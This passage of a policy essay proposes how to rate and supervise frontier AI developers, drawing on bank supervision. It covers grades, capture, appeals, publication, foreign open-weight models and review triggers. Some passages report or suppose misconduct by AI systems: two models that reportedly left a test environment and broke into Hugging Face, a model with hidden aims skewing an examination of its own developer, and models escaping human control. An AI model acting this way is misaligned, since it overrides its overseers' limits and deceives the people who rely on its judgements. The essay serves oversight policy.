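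B's supervisor should also share what it finds with the national authorities. If it found the flaw first, it could tell them which versions of the model were affected and how to test for it. They could then ask D and the other suppliers to run the test. These details would be far more useful to them than B's grade, since a poor security grade doesn't show whether a hiring tool is fair. Sharing the details instead of the grade would also let the supervisor keep the rating confidential, as APRA does.

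The grade shouldn't change D's legal duties either. If it did, a small company might suddenly owe new duties because of a confidential judgement about its supplier. A good grade for A also shouldn't excuse an employer from checking a hiring tool built on A's model, because the employer may use a sound model badly.

To make these exchanges routine, officials would need to know which products depend on which models. They could require every supplier of a high-risk system to name the underlying model and report when it changes. These reports would also help a developer's supervisor assess impact by showing how many sensitive decisions depend on that developer.

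#### What the EU already has

The EU already divides oversight between the AI Office and national authorities, partly according to who built the product. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists exceptions that include systems used by courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions. D built its software on another company's model, so a national authority would supervise it. If B launched a chatbot with the same flaw, the AI Office would supervise that chatbot. Two sets of officials might therefore investigate the same flaw, and neither would see all the evidence unless they shared it.

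Some channels for sharing exist. Gao (2026) describes one in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai. It lets companies that build on a model complain to the AI Office if the model's developer falls short on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. D could use it to complain about B. Members of the public can report suspected breaches by companies that the AI Office supervises, and people who work with a developer can report breaches confidentially.

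Member states were less ready. According to a European Parliament briefing that Gao cites, only eight had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The AI Office can't exchange warnings well with member states if it doesn't know whom to contact.

Officials have also had trouble learning about incidents at developers. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The AI Office then sent model developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission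 was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

These requests could produce much of the evidence needed for a rating. The AI Office could use the answers to compare how well the two companies responded to their incidents, but the Act doesn't require it to turn that comparison into a grade or a stage.

### When every developer is in the top impact tier

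One objection is that the leading developers would all be in impact tier 1, so officials would learn from the rating only that these developers are important, which they already know.

Like the use tiers, the impact tier wouldn't distinguish A from B, but the stage would. A supervisor could leave A in routine supervision while requiring B to fix its security by a set date.

APRA's proposed class for the most significant banks would be just as small. Bank Wiki, an unofficial reference site, counts five banks in it (*AU ADI — Significant Financial Institution (three-tier, proposed)*), and APRA still rates each one individually.

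The impact tier would also become more useful when a company grew. If C's impact index rose tenfold to 22.5 and its controls stayed as bad, its attention index would more than triple, from 24 to 76. C should then move to a higher impact tier and get a full examination, even if it had never been well known. Meituan's rapid rise in the summer of 2026 suggests that such growth could happen within weeks.

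The small number of developers does create a problem for the risk rating, because officials may judge them mainly against one another instead of against a written standard. Anthropic's safety framework scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' study at only 34%, which might look excellent beside the median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let them all lower their standards together.

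Rivals' practices can still help officials decide what is reasonable to ask for. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practices found across the 12 developers would score 54%, so a supervisor could ask for a good deal more than any single developer now promises without asking for anything untried.

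## Could a supervisor run such a system?

A supervisor of AI developers would have to compete with them for staff. Thomas would pay engineers $1 million a year, far more than most government salaries.

### Finding and paying the experts

Britain is furthest ahead in building the sort of team a supervisor would need. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, a June 2026 advert for one of its two leaders. Most of its job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. At the top of that range, almost half the pay is an allowance for technical skill, because the ordinary salary stops at about £75,000.

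The American equivalent, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration has asked to raise this to $27 million and add 34 AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The think tank IFP puts the center's current funding at about $15 million, including a government loan. It estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power.

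Bank supervision employs far more people. Tarullo notes that the Federal Reserve had about 3,700 supervisory staff in 2022, up from 2,448 in 2001. In October 2025, however, it was reported to be planning a 30% cut.

| Body | Size | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About 200 staff | Most offers £65,000 to £145,000; director up to £162,500 |
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year; 34 new AI posts requested | $195,200 in IFP's estimate, with more for senior researchers |
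| Federal Reserve supervision | About 3,700 staff in 2022 | Set by the Federal Reserve, outside the ordinary civil service scale |

Permanent teams for five developers would need only 75 to 100 people, which is manageable. Britain's institute already has that many technical staff, and it pays them at most about a fifth of Thomas's $1 million. It attracts them partly by offering early access to new models and influence over policy. But it hired them mainly to test models and do research, which is different work from examining a company.

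Much of the supervisor's work wouldn't require an AI engineer. An experienced bank examiner could read board minutes, find out who can overrule the safety team and follow up on overdue audit findings. The supervisor would need its most expensive experts for only a few tasks, such as judging whether a capability test was hard enough.

A large staff doesn't guarantee expertise, though. Tarullo doubts that the average supervisor at a large American bank can detect risks that the rules fail to contain. When Signature Bank was growing quickly, its supervisors had trouble even filling the team assigned to it.

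Tarullo's most hopeful suggestion is to have an AI model search confidential records for unusual patterns. Supervisors would have to investigate each one it flagged and record what they did about it. When the supervised companies are AI developers, however, the best model for the job might come from the company under examination, and a model with hidden bad aims would be unreliable for examining its own developer. Officials could run the same records through rival developers' models and compare the results, which would help unless the models shared a weakness.

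### Officials who grow too sympathetic

Supervisors may go easy on a company because they hope it will hire them (material capture), or because years of meetings with its clever, seemingly well-meaning staff have led them to see things as the staff do (cultural capture). AI supervision would be vulnerable to both, because developers pay much more than supervisors do and the field is small enough that examiners and developers' staff may well be former colleagues.

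Wills lists the remedies that financial regulators use, including moving supervisors to another institution at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, examining one subject across several companies at once, and having outsiders review the supervisors' work.

A cooling-off period deals with material capture, which may be the smaller problem. Tarullo cites a 2014 study by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, which concluded that banks hire former supervisors mostly for their expertise, especially when enforcement gets tougher, rather than to reward them for leniency. A long ban could also make recruitment much harder. An engineer willing to give up a large salary to work for the government might still refuse a job that barred them from every leading developer for years afterwards. A ban limited to the developer they had supervised would deter fewer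 recruits. American law already does roughly this with senior bank examiners, who must wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

Rotating supervisors between companies is meant to prevent cultural capture, but each time a supervisor moves, the team loses some of its knowledge of the company. Five years at one AI developer would span many generations of models, while moving everyone each year would leave nobody who understood how the developer worked. An agency could replace a third of each team every year, so that the team always included both newcomers and people who knew the company.

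The evidence is better for letting two agencies examine the same company. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied American banks that state and federal examiners take turns examining. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. The state examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the study found no sign that they were hoping for jobs in banking. Neither agency would have seen this leniency in its own files. For AI, the British and American institutes could take turns examining the same developer, if both governments and the company agreed.

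Outside reviews can change how an agency works, but they don't always. APRA redesigned its rating system after several of them. But Tarullo found that much of the Federal Reserve's criticism of its own supervision before the 2008 crisis reappeared in the reports on the 2023 bank failures. If nobody has to act on a review, the faults it identifies may persist.

Politicians can also influence a supervisor quickly, as the American center shows. The administration hired and dismissed a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. ABC News reports that officials have since asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, and that the center has stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. It would be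 hard to trust a rating from an agency whose leaders could lose their jobs over it, even if closer ties to the president brought the center more money and prominence, as some people think they could.

Secure funding would help. The main American bank regulators have it, because their budgets don't depend on annual votes in Congress. Fixed terms would be less reliable, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can dismiss the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Tarullo expects the ruling to apply to most other independent agencies. Thomas's private board would avoid the problem, because its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years and only the board could remove them.

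### A judgement that the company can't check

Suppose officials give Developer B, the company with excellent models and weak controls, a D for safety culture and therefore tell it to stop giving more staff access to its newest model. B can't compare its grade with Developer A's, because A's is secret. B also couldn't have looked up beforehand exactly what would earn a D.

This violates the rule of law, the principle that people should be able to find out in advance what the law requires and have someone independent check how officials apply it. Wills concedes in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that supervisors have real power and sometimes little accountability. American courts have mostly tolerated this in banking. Tarullo thinks the law supports the courts, but that the Supreme Court may eventually require regulators to put some of their guidance through formal rulemaking,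 with public comment. A new AI supervisor would be in a weaker position than bank regulators, who can point to many decades of legislation and practice.

Much of the objection no longer applies if a rating by itself leads only to closer attention. A poor grade could bring more visits and questions, which take up the company's time but don't restrict what it does. For anything harsher, such as a halt to training, officials would have to prove facts specified in a statute, for example that the developer had failed to contain a model and hadn't fixed the fault by the deadline. The company could contest those facts without arguing about the grade its culture received.

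It would still need a right to challenge the grade, because a bad one may influence every later decision. A workable process might have these parts:

- The supervisor gives written reasons and lets the company correct factual errors before the grade becomes final.
- Officials who took no part in the examination review disputed grades within a few weeks.
- A tribunal whose technical members have security clearance hears appeals against formal orders, and a court decides questions of law.
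- An emergency order stays in force during an appeal, but lapses if officials miss the deadline for justifying it.

Since 1994, American bank regulators have had to offer an internal appeal against ratings. Banks rarely use it, perhaps because they worry about facing the same supervisors next year. An AI developer would have the same worry, and it would be more conspicuous because it wouldn't be one of thousands of supervised companies. Thomas would try to settle disputes by agreeing on repairs and hold formal hearings only for the few that can't be settled. That seems sensible for companies and officials who will have to deal with each other for years.

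Appeals correct only ratings that are too harsh, because companies don't contest generous ones and the people at risk don't know the ratings exist. Tarullo warns that an agency's leaders can weaken regulation without changing any published rule, by telling staff to be more lenient or by demanding more proof before they act. An independent reviewer with full access could re-examine a random sample of good ratings each year. Supervisors who want tougher action should also have a formal way to request it. After the 2023 bank failures, Congress's audit office recommended something similar for bank supervision. As Tarullo describes it, the process would name the officials who decide and set them deadlines, so that it would be clear afterwards who had failed to act.

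### Would publishing a rating cause a run?

Supervisors keep banks' ratings secret mainly to avoid runs by depositors. That reason doesn't apply to an AI developer, which has no depositors. Losing some customers after a bad rating wouldn't make its models more dangerous, and might even lead its managers to fix the problem.

Customers would also probably leave an AI developer more slowly than depositors left Silicon Valley Bank, which they fled in a day. The food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

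Lenders and shareholders can react to a downgrade faster than customers can. A developer that needs constant borrowing to pay for computing power could run short of money if a downgrade frightened its lenders, and might then cut its safety staff. Google's parent company and Meta have long been listed on a stock exchange, and Anthropic joined them in November 2026, so a published downgrade would affect share prices. But listed companies publish bad news all the time, and if a downgrade were kept secret, anyone who knew about it could profit by trading the shares. Officials would have to avoid owning those shares, as bank examiners already must with shares in the banks they oversee.

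Security is a better reason for secrecy. If officials published an F for a developer's protection of its model weights, thieves would know where to try first, and a detailed account of a failed internet restriction might help somebody defeat a similar one elsewhere. These risks are greatest while a weakness remains unfixed, so officials could publish the details after the repair, as software companies often do with security flaws.

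It is harder to judge how candid companies would be. A company may hide its doubts if its answers will affect a public grade, and Tarullo suspects that publishing more supervisory findings would push supervisors towards unrecorded, informal conversations. But Anthropic gave METR access knowing that METR would publish its conclusions, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies object more to exposing particular facts than to being judged in public.

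| Item | When to publish | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rating method and written standards | Always | Companies need to know what officials expect |
| Impact tier | Always | It reveals no weakness |
| Formal orders | At once, with sensitive details removed | Investors and customers may be affected |
| Overall stage | After a delay, or once the company misses a deadline | It rewards quick repairs |
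| Grades for security and containment | After repair | They could guide an attacker |
| Interview notes and trade secrets | Never, except to a court or reviewer | Staff need to speak freely |

This is more openness than APRA allows. Putting the publication duties in law would also be wise. When the American center stopped publishing its reports, Congress had to ask why. Without such duties, a supervisor's leaders could withhold an embarrassing rating just as easily.

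### Foreign developers and models that anyone can download

For governments other than those of the United States and China, nearly every leading developer is foreign. Britain has gained inside access anyway. DSIT, the government department responsible for the AI Security Institute, says the institute has agreements with the major frontier developers and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. These agreements show that a government can examine a foreign company that wants to cooperate, but they are much weaker evidence that it could examine one that doesn't.

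China's developers are the hardest case, because many of them publish their models' weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China investigated how American businesses use these models and issued a joint report in November 2026. The two chairmen want the United States to rely less on these models, so the report isn't neutral, but much of its evidence comes from the businesses themselves.

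A supervisor who measured a developer's importance by its American revenue would miss any use that the developer isn't paid for. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS reports that neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything.

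The models are also hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without telling anyone where it came from. The next company in the chain may not know that it depends on a Chinese developer.

An American supervisor couldn't inspect Alibaba's security or question its directors, so it would have to rate the company from public documents and show a wide range of uncertainty. But it could test the published model thoroughly without Alibaba's permission. Information about security against theft also matters less for that model, because anyone can download its weights. The supervisor would learn little about the models Alibaba hasn't released.

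#### Conditions on users at home

A government has power over the businesses that use a foreign model, even when it has none over the developer. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and having officials evaluate the models systematically.

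The list would help almost any supervisor by showing how many products depended on each model. It would work only for periods when companies had kept honest records, which is a good reason to start early.

The ban is less precise because it depends on a model's nationality and treats a harmless Chinese model the same as a dangerous one. A rating system could instead restrict any downloadable model that failed certain tests, including an American one, much as Thomas's register of approved models would. But the House Homeland Security Committee argues in its report that ordinary tests may not detect some differences in how Chinese models behave. If officials suspect hidden instructions that no test can find, the developer's home country is relevant evidence, at least for a power station or a military contractor.

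None of these conditions would stop a criminal. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the committee, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks' own choice of AI supplier would have made no difference. At most, they could have learned from a rating that such a tool existed and strengthened their defences before the attack.

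#### Sharing the work between countries

Bank supervisors face a milder version of this problem with international banks. The supervisor in a bank's home country usually leads, and meets regularly with supervisors in the other countries where the bank operates to share findings. The same arrangement would suit AI developers, since Britain, Australia and the EU wouldn't each have to send a full team to San Francisco. But no American agency currently has the powers to lead it.

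Thomas cites a proposal from Google under which each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. That would spare developers a lot of duplicate testing, but it would give a country with a weak supervisor the power to approve models for everyone else. Countries could begin by sharing test results and incident reports, and keep making their own approval decisions until they had reason to trust each other's. China seems unlikely to join soon, but it might still exchange warnings about a model that had escaped human control, because such a model would threaten Chinese companies too.

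### Keeping up with new models

APRA generally reviews an institution's impact tier once a year, which is reasonable for banks because most change slowly. The ranking of the leading AI models can change within weeks, and a developer's potential for harm can change almost as fast.

In April 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. By September, an American developer had reported that the newest model from Zhipu, the Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, could build complete cyber attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Zhipu had published the model's weights, and the House Homeland Security Committee says that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing would remove the safeguards. A supervisor that had reviewed Zhipu's impact tier in the spring would have spent months relying on a badly outdated judgement.

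Certain events should therefore prompt an immediate review, with an annual review to catch slower changes. Officials needn't redo the whole rating each time:

| Event | What officials review |
|---|---|
| Tests reveal a new dangerous capability | Impact tier and the matching safeguards |
| The developer plans to give a new model to most of its staff | Impact tier, containment and monitoring |
| The developer plans to publish a model's weights | Impact tier and likely misuse, before publication |
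| An important control fails | That control, and every model that relies on it |
| The developer weakens its safety policy or loses its head of safety | Governance |
| The number of dependent businesses rises sharply | Impact tier and plans for keeping the service running |

The developer would usually learn of these events first and might prefer not to report them. Officials could check some independently by testing public models, counting dependent products and listening to whistleblowers. They could also lower a developer's governance grade for reporting late.

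A long list of triggers could also do harm. Developers adjust their models constantly, and if every adjustment prompted a review, examiners would have no time for other work. The list could also become the kind of checklist that worries Tarullo, so each team should keep some time for questions it chooses itself.

Reviews also have to be quick. OpenAI's suspension of its frontier training in September lasted 11 days, so a rating committee that met every quarter could have missed it. A small group of senior officials could provisionally raise a developer's impact tier or stage within a day or two, and a full panel could confirm or reverse the change within a month. Lowering a tier or stage should take longer, because a mistaken increase would subject the developer to a few unnecessary visits, while a mistaken reduction could leave a dangerous model with too little scrutiny just as its developer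 releases it.
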